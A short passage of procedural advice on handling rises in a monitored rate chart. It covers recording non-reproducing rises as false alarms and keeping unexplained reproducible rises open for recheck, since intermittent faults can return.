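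If a rise doesn't reproduce and the following days look normal, the team can record it as a false alarm and later use these records to estimate how often the chart is wrong. If the rise does reproduce but has no known cause, the team should keep the case open and set a date to check again, even if the rate falls on its own, because an intermittent fault can disappear for a week and return.
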